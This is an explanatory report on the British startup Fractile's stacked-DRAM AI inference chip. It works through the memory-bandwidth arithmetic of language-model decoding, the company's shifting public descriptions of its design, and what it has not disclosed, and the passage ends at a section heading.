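# Fractile's AI inference chip: design, target workloads, performance claims and route to production

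## Fractile and the memory problem its chip is meant to solve

Fractile is a British company that designs chips and server systems for running trained AI models. Walter Goodwin founded it in 2022 while a doctoral student at Oxford's Robotics Institute, according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026), and its staff work in London and Bristol. On 11 November 2026 two public investors, the UK government's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, joined its $720 million funding round. According to the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), Fractile's hardware will run AI faster, on less energy and at lower cost. Fractile plans its first commercial chip for 2027, and Stanciuc (2026), in *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*, noted that no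 production chip has yet shown the gains the company expects.

Goodwin came to chips from robotics. In a January 2025 interview reprinted in BeBeez's *AI chip startup Fractile is grappling with the inference time concept* (2025), he recalled trying to build general-purpose "robot brains" and becoming convinced that a few very large models would replace the separate neural networks that companies used to train for each task. If a few models handle most tasks, the pressing question becomes how to run them at that scale. Goodwin decided that existing hardware was not suited to the job, for reasons to do with memory.

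### One request, step by step

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is small and old by present standards, but it serves as an example here because its dimensions are public. Its 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, as Singh calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

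Suppose a user pastes in a contract of about ten pages (roughly 6,000 tokens) and asks which clauses allow either side to terminate. In the first phase, called prefill, the hardware passes all 6,000 tokens through the model together, layer by layer. At each layer it computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The key helps determine how much a later token draws on this one, and the value is what the later token draws. The system stores these results in the KV cache so that it never has to compute them again. For this model, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or roughly 2 GB for the contract.

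Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and decode begins. To get the second token, the hardware runs the entire model again on the token it just produced. It fetches all the weights, checks the new token against every key in the cache, and adds an entry to the cache. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 such passes, which cannot run in parallel because each needs the previous token as its input. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens the cache to a private notebook that grows by one entry per token and is reread in full at every step.

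So each pass moves about 142 GB, and an answer of less than a page requires moving about 71 terabytes from memory to the arithmetic units. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights. This reduces the data moved for a single request, but all the weights still have to stay in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token.

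### SRAM, DRAM and HBM

How long it takes to fetch 142 GB depends on where the data is stored. SRAM (static random-access memory) sits on the processor chip, next to the arithmetic units, and is the fastest common kind of memory. It also takes up more space, because an SRAM cell typically needs six transistors to hold one bit, while DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) needs one transistor and a capacitor. Manufacturers normally make DRAM on separate chips, where it is much denser, but the data has further to travel and arrives more slowly. A GPU uses both. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) describes the arrangement as a hierarchy, with small, fast caches inside each block of arithmetic units, a cache that all the blocks share, and a large, slower main memory.

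In most AI GPUs, that main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacks of DRAM dies beside the processor in the same package. The short distance and very large number of connections greatly increase bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross per second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, at 48 GB and 1,638 GB per second. An ordinary DDR5 server module holds more, 64 GB, but delivers only 51 GB per second. HBM is expensive, and its cost per gigabyte rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025.

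For example, Nvidia lists Rubin, its current data-centre GPU, with 288 GB of HBM4 and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second. Some descriptions of the chip still give 22 TB per second, a figure from a preliminary datasheet that Nvidia issued in June 2026.

Nvidia also sells the Groq 3, an inference processor built around SRAM and meant to work alongside Rubin. Hashrate Index puts its SRAM at about 500 MB, so holding Llama's weights alone would take some 280 of these chips. Groq and another American company, Cerebras, both began with designs that relied on SRAM and used no external memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the space, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. SRAM is also unlikely to catch up. Goodwin told Flaherty in *CEO interview* that SRAM is no longer shrinking quickly from one manufacturing generation to the next, while the silicon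 it occupies has become much more expensive.

### Why the arithmetic units sit idle

This example assumes, generously, that one Rubin GPU processes the contract with every part running at its rated speed. Nvidia rates the GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In prefill, the GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory for all 6,000 tokens. Fetching the weights takes about 7 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 200, so memory does not limit the speed of prefill.

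In decode, by contrast, fetching data takes far longer than arithmetic, because the hardware has to fetch the weights again for each token. One pass takes 7.4 milliseconds for the data and less than 0.04 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle over 99% of the time. The full answer takes about 3.7 seconds, at 135 tokens per second. A GPU with twice the arithmetic power and the same memory would take just as long.

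Singh similarly finds that the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, works at about 1/295 of the intensity needed to keep its arithmetic units busy when decoding for one user, and that no improvement in low-level software can raise utilisation above a fraction of one percent. Moving data from memory also takes energy. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules. Those figures come from an older manufacturing process, but they find that the gap has not narrowed in proportion to improvements in logic.

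Operators can work around this problem in several ways. They can store the weights in fewer bits, so there is less data to move. They can split a model over several GPUs and use all their memory at once, but the chips must then exchange frequent messages, each of which adds a delay. Most importantly, they can batch, which means decoding many users' requests in the same pass, so the weights are read from memory once for the whole batch.

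Batching greatly increases a GPU's total output, up to a point. Rubin has 148 GB left after storing the weights, enough for the caches of about 70 requests like the one above. With that many requests, each pass reads the whole memory and takes 15 milliseconds. Each user's speed halves to about 67 tokens per second, but the GPU's total output rises from 135 tokens per second to roughly 4,700. This gain is why operators batch requests, but a machine's total output is a poor guide to how fast any one person gets an answer. The arithmetic units would still be idle about five-sixths of the time.

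The KV cache limits how much batching can help. Users can share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache, which no other request can use (except where two prompts begin with the same text). The caches therefore take up memory and bandwidth in proportion to the number of users. *PipeMax* (2026) gives an example with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, in which a batch of 512 requests, each only 1,024 tokens long, needs about 133 GB of cache. Longer conversations need larger caches. At 128,000 tokens, the length of a long report or a sizeable codebase, one conversation with Llama would have a cache of 42 GB by Singh's figures. Three of those would fit on the Rubin GPU beside the weights, and its total output would drop to a little over 200 tokens per second. Batching therefore does little for long requests, and AI use has been moving toward long inputs and long chains of reasoning.

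Training largely avoids this problem. The text already exists, so the hardware can process many tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and do plenty of arithmetic with each weight it fetches. A training run also lasts weeks with nobody waiting for the next word, so what counts is the total work done. GPUs developed under those conditions. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, write that inference chips have historically been scaled-down training systems, and that as of January 2026 no GPU or Google TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference. They add that prefill and decode often run on different servers already. A newcomer's chip could therefore find a use even if it were good only at decode.

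The imbalance has also been growing. Ma and Patterson calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Stanciuc reports Goodwin as saying that chips have become about a million times faster in 25 years while memory bandwidth has grown only 40-fold, and that today's leading models are "drinking through a straw". These accounts are hard to reconcile, because bandwidth that grew 17-fold in ten years can hardly have grown only 40-fold in 25, unless Goodwin has another kind of memory in mind. Ma and Patterson's figure probably understates the growth in arithmetic speed for AI, since it counts 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models rarely use. Both accounts show arithmetic speed outpacing memory bandwidth, and the case for a different sort of chip holds even without Goodwin's larger figure.

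Fractile aims to generate thousands of tokens per second from large models at very long contexts, according to its job advertisement *Early Career Device Software Engineer* (2026). The single GPU above generated only 135 tokens per second, at a short context. Fractile proposes to stack DRAM and logic in one three-dimensional unit to get more bandwidth than HBM offers and more capacity than SRAM offers.

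It is harder to tell whether it can do so, because nobody outside Fractile has published a measurement of one of its chips. In July 2024 the company had tested its designs only in computer simulation, as Kahn reported in *Startup with 'radical' concept for AI chips emerges from stealth* (2024). By November 2026 it had prototypes, but Stanciuc's account gives no test results from them. The other evidence is indirect and varies widely in quality. Anyone can check arithmetic like the sums above, but it applies to every chip with a given bandwidth and can't establish that Fractile's will have that bandwidth. Other groups' test chips show what stacked memory has achieved in silicon, but their designs may differ from Fractile's in ways that matter. Measurements of GPUs and other machines already in use show the performance Fractile has to beat, though that will have changed by 2027. Investors and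 would-be customers may have seen data that the public has not, so their money is some evidence, but outsiders can't inspect their reasons. Fractile's own statements are the most direct source on the design, but Fractile also has the most to gain from them. The company has named dates before, so its track record is also evidence about the 2027 date.

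## What Fractile has said about its design

Fractile's plan to stack DRAM on logic became public only in November 2026. For most of the previous two years, the company called its approach in-memory compute, and some reports described the memory as SRAM.

When Fractile announced itself in July 2024, Goodwin told Kahn that the design keeps the data for a computation next to the transistors that do the arithmetic. He said this would go further than Groq's SRAM-based chips by merging memory and processing into a single component. XPU.pub's *Fractile Computes in Memory for AI Inference*, an analyst's note on the launch, describes custom circuits that multiply, add and store data, and says Fractile withheld the details.

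Fractile also said at the launch that it had filed patents on key circuits and on its approach to in-memory compute, according to eeNews Europe's *Fractile raises 15m for AI in memory compute*. Searches under the company's name find no published applications, so it is still unclear what the patents cover. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, so anything Fractile filed before the launch should have become public by early 2026. The applications may be in someone else's name, or Fractile may have withdrawn them.

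In October 2024, Andes Technology announced that Fractile had licensed one of its processor designs. Andes Technology (2024) wrote that Fractile's circuits would carry out 99.99% of the operations for inference in on-chip memory, so that the weights would not have to travel to and from a processor. Three days later the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, named Fractile as one of 12 projects in a programme to make AI hardware cheaper. Fractile received £5 million (Tech.eu, *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme*, 2024). ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) describes the project as in-memory analogue arrays for matrix multiplication, with arithmetic at reduced precision.

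The word SRAM comes from Flaherty, who interviewed Goodwin when a test chip was a month from tape-out (when a finished design goes to the factory) and summarised the design as in-memory compute with SRAM. Former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger praised the "in-memory compute approach" when he invested in early 2025, but The Stack, in *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger invests in British AI hardware startup Fractile*, could not establish which form of in-memory compute the company meant.

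### How a memory array multiplies

Most of the arithmetic in decode is multiplying a matrix by a vector. The matrix holds weights from one layer of the model, and the vector represents the current token at that layer. To get each number of the output, the hardware multiplies every number in the vector by its own weight and adds up the products. One matrix in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights, while the vector has only 8,192 numbers. A GPU moves all 67 million weights to its arithmetic units, whereas in-memory compute leaves the weights in place and sends the vector to the memory.

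An output with inputs 2, 0 and 3 and weights 3, 1 and 2 should be 2×3 + 0×1 + 3×2 = 12.

In a digital design, the SRAM cells store the weights in binary as 11, 01 and 10. The inputs are 10, 00 and 11, and the chip feeds them in one bit at a time, starting with the leading bits, 1, 0 and 1. A small logic gate next to each cell multiplies the stored bit by the incoming bit, giving 1 only if both are 1. Adders then combine the results. The leading bits select the first and third weights, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. The trailing bits, 0, 0 and 1, select only the third weight, which gives 2. A leading bit is worth twice as much as a trailing one, so the circuit doubles the 5 and adds the 2 to get 12.

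The result is exact, and an array can work on many outputs at once. *A 28-nm Compute SRAM With Bit-Serial Logic/Arithmetic Operations* describes a memory that computes bit by bit on numbers from one to 64 bits wide, including floating-point numbers (the format with a movable decimal point that AI models mostly use). This memory needs more space because each cell has eight transistors instead of the usual six.

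In an analogue design, the addition happens on the wires. The chip turns each input into a pulse whose length represents its value, here 2, 0 and 3 units. It sends the pulses into all three rows at once, whereas an ordinary memory reads one row at a time. Every cell that holds a 1 passes charge to or from its column's shared wire, called the bit line, for as long as the pulse lasts. In the column with the leading bits of the weights (1, 0, 1), the wire's charge changes by 2 + 3 = 5 units. In the column with the trailing bits (1, 1, 0), it changes by 2 + 0 = 2. A converter measures the voltage on each wire and turns it into a digital number, and ordinary logic doubles the 5 and adds the 2. *Compute memory*, a US patent filed in 2015, describes one of many variations, in which the pulses follow a binary scale so that the charge on a single bit line represents a whole stored number.

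Adding this way uses very little energy, because the charge accumulates on its own. The answer is approximate because transistors differ slightly, noise disturbs small voltages, and a wire has a limited voltage range to divide among what may be hundreds of rows. The converters also use area and energy, and more precise converters use more of both. Analogue designs therefore tend to use low-precision numbers, as in ARIA's description of Fractile's project.

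A language model also needs operations other than matrix-vector multiplication. Analogue arrays can't perform these directly, so designers surround the arrays with conventional digital circuits (Wong, Feinberg and Ghose, 2026, *DARTH-PUM*). *A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory Computing* (Jia, Ozatay and colleagues, 2021) describes a 16-nanometre chip built this way, whose cores combine partly analogue arrays with digital circuits beside the memory.

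The vector processor design that Fractile licensed from Andes fits the same pattern. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and it could handle the steps that the arrays could not. Goodwin gave another reason for the deal in the announcement, saying that a part that runs ordinary software helps the hardware keep up with the leading models, which can change overnight while chips take time to bring to market.

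If the arrays are SRAM, the design has limited memory capacity, like any other SRAM chip, and the extra gates or converters reduce it somewhat further. XPU.pub gives the example of Tesla's D1, a Dojo supercomputer chip that has a block of memory beside each of its 354 cores. That memory was too small, and Tesla had to add HBM. Fractile knew of this problem in 2024, since XPU.pub reports that the company wanted the design to stay economical for models of 400 billion weights and more.

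### The conflicting accounts of 2026

Fractile raised $220 million in May 2026. In a statement quoted in Evertiq's *Fractile raises $220M to build next generation of inference hardware* (2026), the company said memory bandwidth was the main limit on inference speed. Two reports on 13 May gave incompatible accounts of the chip's memory. The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) reported that the chip performs matrix multiplications inside SRAM cells. SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026) reported that Goodwin had told the Wall Street Journal the chip uses neither traditional HBM nor on-chip SRAM.

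Goodwin's remark, though reported second-hand, is better evidence than The Next Web's mention of SRAM cells, which gives no source. SiliconANGLE took the remark to mean that the design was entirely novel, but it is also compatible with a more familiar design that uses DRAM, because HBM is only one way of packaging DRAM. Goodwin almost certainly did not mean that the chip has no SRAM at all, since nearly every processor uses a little for short-term storage. The remark more likely means that the weights are stored somewhere other than SRAM.

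Fractile's recruitment over the summer suggested that its design involves DRAM. In July the company was looking for a *DRAM Product Engineer* (2026) to test DRAM and trace faults to individual cells and wires, skills that would be less useful to a company that bought finished memory modules. In August it listed "3D IC and wafer stacking" among the experience it wanted in a *Product & Yield Engineer (Data-focused)* (2026).

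Fractile's November announcement confirmed that the chip uses a "uniquely close co-design of DRAM and logic stacked in 3D". Phil Chambers, a partner at the investment firm Balderton, said that the DRAM goes directly on top of the logic, according to Evertiq. These statements supersede several descriptions of the chip that are still in circulation.

Accounts of a chip without DRAM go back to 2024, when Goodwin contrasted the design with GPUs that fetch data from separate DRAM chips. Those accounts are now wrong, whether or not they were right then. The description of the chip as SRAM-based traces to Flaherty's interview and is also out of date, at least for the memory that holds the model. Sacra's *Fractile*, a profile for investors, wrongly lists HBM among the scarce supplies that Fractile must secure. Goodwin had already said that the chip doesn't use HBM.

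The analogue label is harder to dismiss because it rests on the ARIA project, and ARIA's *Scaling Compute* states that Fractile hopes to use the results in its inference hardware. But that was the aim of a research grant, and the November announcement doesn't mention analogue arithmetic. The company's hiring suggests a digital chip. In April 2026 it advertised for a *Senior Processor Architect* (2026) who understood floating-point engines for matrices and vectors, and in September for a *Lead PPA Engineer* (2026) to improve the speed, power use and area of digital arithmetic circuits. Analogue chips also need digital engineers, so these advertisements don't rule out an analogue component, but they make it less likely that analogue arrays do most of the computation in the first product.

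"In-memory compute" may still be a fair name for Fractile's design. D-Matrix, an American competitor, calls its stacked DRAM design "3DIMC", short for 3D in-memory compute, according to eeNews Europe's *3D DRAM breakthrough promises major AI inference performance gains*. Some engineers use "in-memory compute" only when the memory cells take part in the arithmetic, while others also use it when the arithmetic units are very close to the memory. Fractile describes DRAM and logic as two stacked parts, which suggests that the logic does the calculating, but the company has not said so.

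### A new design or a late disclosure

If Flaherty's summary was accurate, Fractile changed its chip's main memory between that interview and May 2026. It would have had good reason to, because by 2026 it was promising very long contexts, and SRAM takes up too much silicon per bit to hold the large KV caches that these need. There are also hints that the packaging was unsettled until quite late. The Processor Architect's duties in April included evaluating "advanced packaging options". Fractile also advertised for a *Senior Silicon Substrate & Packaging Manufacturing Engineer* in Taiwan, and the staff numbers in the advertisement suggest that it dates from around the start of 2026. For that post, Fractile asked for experience with conventional flip-chip packages, in which a chip sits face down on its base, and treated experience with HBM packaging as a bonus. However, stacked chips also need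 flip-chip packages, and a company can study packaging for its next product when the first is already fixed.

It is also possible that Fractile had stacked DRAM in mind much earlier but did not disclose it. "On-chip memory" and "a single component" could both describe DRAM bonded to a logic chip, and the analogue work for ARIA could have been a side project.

Kahn noted in 2024 that a new chip design takes at least two years to reach full production. For a chip due in 2027, Fractile would probably have had to choose its memory by 2025, so a switch in the spring of 2026 would be surprising. It is unclear from the public record whether Fractile switched earlier.

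In 2024 Fractile based its promise of a hundredfold speed-up on simulations of its design at the time. If that design computed in SRAM, the simulations are weak evidence about a chip with stacked DRAM, and so is the 99.99% figure in the Andes announcement. Some of the 2024 plan appears to have survived. In July 2026 Fractile was still recruiting people to write code for RISC-V, the open processor standard that the Andes design follows, and for its own custom instruction set (*Embedded & Low-Level Software Engineer*, 2026).

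### Boards, servers and software

Fractile is developing complete systems around the chip. Flaherty reported reference designs, detailed plans that others can build from, for everything up to full racks in cloud data centres. The DRAM advertisement mentions a high-volume circuit board that carries several accelerator chips and connects through PCIe Gen6, a version of the standard link between a server's main processor and its add-in hardware. In January 2026 the company sought a *Senior Signal Integrity Engineer* (2026) to work on the whole system, including the board layout, cabling, power regulators and support processors. Engineers at a new site in Bristol will build the chips into AI infrastructure and run a software testing lab, according to Computing's *Fractile announces £100m expansion amid wider push for UK AI leadership*. Sacra expects Fractile to sell whole servers or racks, which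 would be consistent with this system-level work.

Fractile's software has to make an unfamiliar chip usable by people who run their models on GPUs, most of whom work through a few widely used programs. PyTorch is a standard toolkit for building and running models, and vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that take in users' requests, batch them and manage their KV caches. Fractile has been hiring a *Senior ML Runtime Engineer* to connect its hardware to all three. If this works, an operator could move a model to Fractile's machines without rewriting the service around it.

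Fractile needs a compiler to translate models into the chip's instructions, a driver so that Linux can communicate with the board, and firmware to start the board securely. Its engineers are writing much of this software before the chip exists. They test it on a simulator that runs across multiple machines and checks the firmware, compiler and runtime, according to the job advertisement *Senior Simulation Engineer* (2026). This functional simulator can show that a program gives the right results, but predicting how fast the program will run takes a separate performance model.

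Goodwin argued in 2024 that Fractile's software could be simpler than CUDA, the programming system that ties many developers to Nvidia, because much of what CUDA does is make up for GPUs not being designed for AI. Kahn added that earlier chip start-ups had lost developers by neglecting software. Fractile has taken that lesson seriously. It grew from 14 people in July 2024 to more than 110 two years later, divided about evenly between hardware and software. It is less clear that the software will be simple, since the July advertisement for software engineers includes tuning routines one instruction at a time, the kind of work that also makes CUDA hard to match.

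Chambers also mentioned machine-learning research as one of the layers that Fractile owns. In *Building the next generation of inference hardware*, Aydin Senkut of Felicis, another investor, says the company works on foundational AI research, the chip's internal architecture and the factory process. None of the public descriptions explain what the AI research consists of. One plausible purpose is to find out how far Fractile can reduce the precision of a model's numbers before its answers get worse.

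### What Fractile has not disclosed

Fractile has no factory of its own and has not named the ones it will use. It has advertised for a Staff Foundry Technical Manager to represent it at "Taiwan-based foundry partners", strongly preferring candidates with experience of 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. This narrows the options for making the logic chip but does not identify the manufacturer or the process. The maker of the DRAM and the number of DRAM layers on each logic chip are also unknown.

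Fractile has not given a bandwidth in bytes per second. It has said "radically better" than HBM, without specifying which generation of HBM it means or whether the comparison is per chip, per watt or per pound. In a 2025 interview that appears in GIXtools' *Startup Fractile tackles AI inference bottlenecks with new chip design*, Goodwin spoke of a hundredfold increase in "effective bandwidth". But he was describing memory and processing fused on a single chip, and the figure may not apply to the stacked design. On capacity, Fractile has said only that there will be enough for the world's largest models at long context. It has not said how many chips that would take. Running a model on one board or across a whole rack would both fit that description, but the two would differ greatly in cost and in the delays from chips exchanging data.

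Fractile has not announced which number formats its first chip will support. In April 2026 it was still evaluating "compact number formats", at least for its longer-term plans. The choice affects speed comparisons, because a high rate of tokens per second may come as much from storing the weights in fewer bits as from the hardware. Fractile has also not published a power rating or price for a chip, board or rack.

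## What arithmetic shows about the target workloads and the memory they need

Fractile justifies a faster chip by pointing to jobs that take a model days to finish. In a May 2026 blog post quoted by BusinessCloud, Goodwin wrote that language models already produce up to 100 million tokens on the hardest problems. He expected such work to spread from agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software largely on its own, to drug discovery, materials discovery and other fields that need long chains of reasoning. In *Fractile Raises $220M as AI’s Inference Problem Gets Expensive*, Hawley quotes him as saying he cares less about cutting a ten-second reply to a tenth of a second than about shortening jobs that take days, weeks or months.

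Goodwin gives 40 tokens per second as the typical speed on existing chips. At that speed, 100 million tokens take 2.5 million seconds, or 28.9 days. At 1,200 tokens per second they take about 23 hours.

The division is correct, but it assumes that all the tokens are generated one after another. Jobs of this size probably consist of many separate model calls, some of which can run in parallel. Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M* reports that Fractile speaks of models being "orchestrated" over long outputs. If a job could be split into ten equal, independent parts, ten agents generating 40 tokens per second each would finish it in under three days, without a new chip.

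How much of the work is sequential depends on the task, and Fractile and its backers have cited examples that differ in this respect. Senkut likens long AI reasoning to Andrew Wiles's years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the final insight came after many dead ends and extra workers might not have helped much. Fractile has pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, according to Pulse 2.0's *Fractile: $220 Million Raised*. AlphaGo became superhuman by running its neural network on many possible future positions. Computers can evaluate many of those positions at once, so AlphaGo supports the case for more total inference better than the case for a faster single stream.

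Software agents also read a lot of text. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis is building from recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens long, and in the typical case a server could reuse stored results for up to 99.2% of it. Hardware for these jobs therefore has to hold long inputs in memory as well as generate text quickly.

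### The bandwidth limit

The time that one GPU takes to answer a question about a contract follows from a general rule:

Decode steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

A step can't finish before its data arrives, however fast the arithmetic is. A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 50 billion weights of one byte each, each step reads 50 GB. One stream at 40 tokens per second then needs 50 × 40 = 2,000 GB per second, or 2 TB/s. At 1,200 tokens per second, it needs 60 TB/s.

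Nvidia's Rubin, with 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, could run at most 384 steps per second with this model. Four Rubin GPUs together have 77 TB/s, so on paper they could already serve one user at 1,200 tokens per second, but hardly anyone would pay for that. Operators accept much lower speeds so that each machine can serve many users. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, making each user's stream ten times faster cut each GPU's total output about 30-fold. Fractile has to offer 1,200 tokens per second at a price customers will pay, which is harder than reaching the speed.

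### Adding the KV cache

For long jobs, the KV cache can matter more than the weights. With the standard form of attention (the part of the model that looks back at earlier tokens), its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens

The formula multiplies by 2 because the system stores both a key and a value. Attention has several "heads" that process earlier tokens separately. In many recent models, each group of heads shares one set of keys and values, so the formula counts each shared set once.

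Suppose the 50-billion-weight model has 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, and stores each number in one byte. Each token then adds 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes to the key-value cache. A 140,000-token input takes up 17 GB, and a million tokens take up 123 GB, more than twice the size of the model. Keeping all 100 million tokens of Goodwin's example in one context would take 12 TB, which is another reason to think such jobs run as many shorter calls.

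With a full context of a million tokens, each step moves 173 GB of weights and cache, so 1,200 steps per second need 207 TB/s. The cache grows with the output, as *How fast can an LLM go?* points out, so a job that starts with an empty context reads about half as much cache per step on average.

### What a batch can share

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, calculate the time to fetch a batch's data as the weights plus every user's cache, divided by the system's total bandwidth. For the illustrative model at 1,200 steps per second, this gives:

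| Users | Context per user | Data read per step | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 51 GB | 61 TB/s | 61 TB/s |
| 32 | 10,000 tokens | 89 GB | 107 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| 1 | 1 million tokens | 173 GB | 207 TB/s | 207 TB/s |
| 32 | 1 million tokens | 3,982 GB | 4,779 TB/s | 149 TB/s |

A batch of 32 reduces the bandwidth needed per user by about 95% with short contexts, but by only 28% with million-token contexts. The workload in the last row would also fill the memory of 14 Rubin GPUs, whose combined bandwidth would allow 67 steps per second. Long context is a sensible target for a newcomer because batching helps least there.

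Model designers are working on the same problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, compresses the keys and values into a smaller record. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both at two bytes per number. A million tokens would need 70 GB instead of 516 GB. Other designs store the cache in fewer bits or let each token look back at only part of the text, though a model that sees only a recent window gets worse at long-context reasoning. These savings also help GPUs, so they reduce the need for a special chip.

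### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At one byte per weight, a single stream running at 1,200 steps per second needs 44 TB/s of memory bandwidth to read the weights, while a dense model of the same total size would need 805 TB/s.

Batching removes much of this saving, because different users' tokens go to different experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. If 32 tokens were spread evenly and independently, they would use about 64% of the experts, and each step would read roughly 430 GB of weights. That is about 14 GB per user, against 37 GB for a single user. A batch of 32 cuts the weights read per user 32-fold in a dense model, but less than threefold here. Much larger batches reduce the amount per user further, because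 a step never has to read more than 671 GB of weights, however many users share it.

So the effect on Fractile's case is mixed, and Ma and Patterson add that these models need more communication between chips.

### Why SRAM alone is too small

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. Holding them in SRAM would take 2,000 chips with 0.5 GB each, about what Nvidia's Groq 3 has. One user's million-token cache, at the size calculated above, would take another 246 chips. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights in HBM.

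HBM is the obvious choice for capacity alone, but 3D-stacked DRAM is attractive for its higher ratio of bandwidth to capacity, which is the number of times per second that a chip can read its entire memory. Rubin, which uses HBM, has a ratio of 67. Davies and colleagues model a hypothetical chip with 36 GB of 3D-stacked DRAM and 30 TB/s of bandwidth, which gives a ratio of about 830. Their hypothetical SRAM chip, with 0.512 GB and 117 TB/s, has a ratio of nearly 230,000.

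At 1,200 steps per second, Rubin can read only 16 GB of its 288 GB in each step, so a dense model running that fast would leave the other 94% of an expensive memory unused. The SRAM chip could read its entire contents 190 times in one step, so its buyer pays for bandwidth that the model can't use. The stacked chip could read 25 GB of its 36 GB, so its bandwidth and capacity are much better matched.

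This is probably the best technical argument for Fractile's choice of memory, but it depends on Nvidia's assumed numbers, and those for Fractile's chip may be quite different. The stacked chip in the Nvidia study holds far less than an HBM chip, and a trillion weights would fill 28 stacked chips before adding any caches. *DeepStack* (2026), a paper on designing accelerators of this kind, also notes that the largest models exceed a single chip's capacity even with stacked DRAM. HBM also looks better for mixture-of-experts models in small batches, because most of their weights are stored but not used in any given step.

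### Fourteen microseconds per layer

At 1,200 steps per second, each step lasts 833 microseconds. The layers run one after another, so in a 60-layer model each layer gets about 14 microseconds. In that time the hardware has to fetch the layer's weights and cache, do the arithmetic and pass any messages between chips.

When several chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16 chips. Over 60 layers, the exchanges take 270 microseconds, almost a third of the step. That leaves the memory 563 microseconds to deliver the 50 GB, which raises the bandwidth needed from 60 to 89 TB/s. For groups of fewer than 16 chips, they assume 0.2 microseconds per exchange, or 36 microseconds per step. More memory capacity therefore also helps speed, because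 a model that fits on fewer chips spends less time on exchanges.

These delays can take longer than everything else combined. *FLINT* (2026), a paper on adding flash memory to AI accelerators, examines the smallest HBM systems that can hold its test models with 128,000 tokens of context. With one to four users, communication and synchronisation take up 52% to 85% of the time per token, and arithmetic takes up less than 2%.

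Zhao and colleagues calculated a speed limit from communication alone, so faster memory would not raise it. They assumed that each device holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that the tokens travel to their experts and back at every layer. Over ordinary 400-gigabit network links, this takes 242 microseconds per layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so the limit is 67 tokens per second for each user. With the much faster links inside Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, a layer takes about 13 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. That is also Goodwin's target, but Zhao and colleagues call the figure purely theoretical.

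Current GPUs also fall far short of what their bandwidth allows. Shan and colleagues consider a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s. The model GLM-5, with four-bit weights, reads about 21 GB per token, so bandwidth alone would permit 3,047 tokens per second for one user. The server runs far below that rate because conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, and the GPU loses time starting each one and waiting for it to finish. The delay before the memory responds has also not improved, although bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each GPU generation.

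Bandwidth isn't the main constraint for a single user on such a server, although Goodwin implies that it is. It matters more with many users or very long contexts. Groq and Cerebras have built hardware that avoids much of the start-up delay, and Fractile may do the same. But its chip will need more than fast memory to reach 1,200 tokens per second.

The Nvidia study suggests that the target is physically possible. In its model, systems with 2025's HBM3E memory level off at about 750 tokens per second per user for Llama 405B. Quadrupling the bandwidth roughly triples the speed, to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second at 128,000 tokens of context. The study concludes that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would take smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. The study's model leaves out software delays, which Shan and colleagues blame for slow GPUs, so real systems would be slower.

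### More tokens from each step

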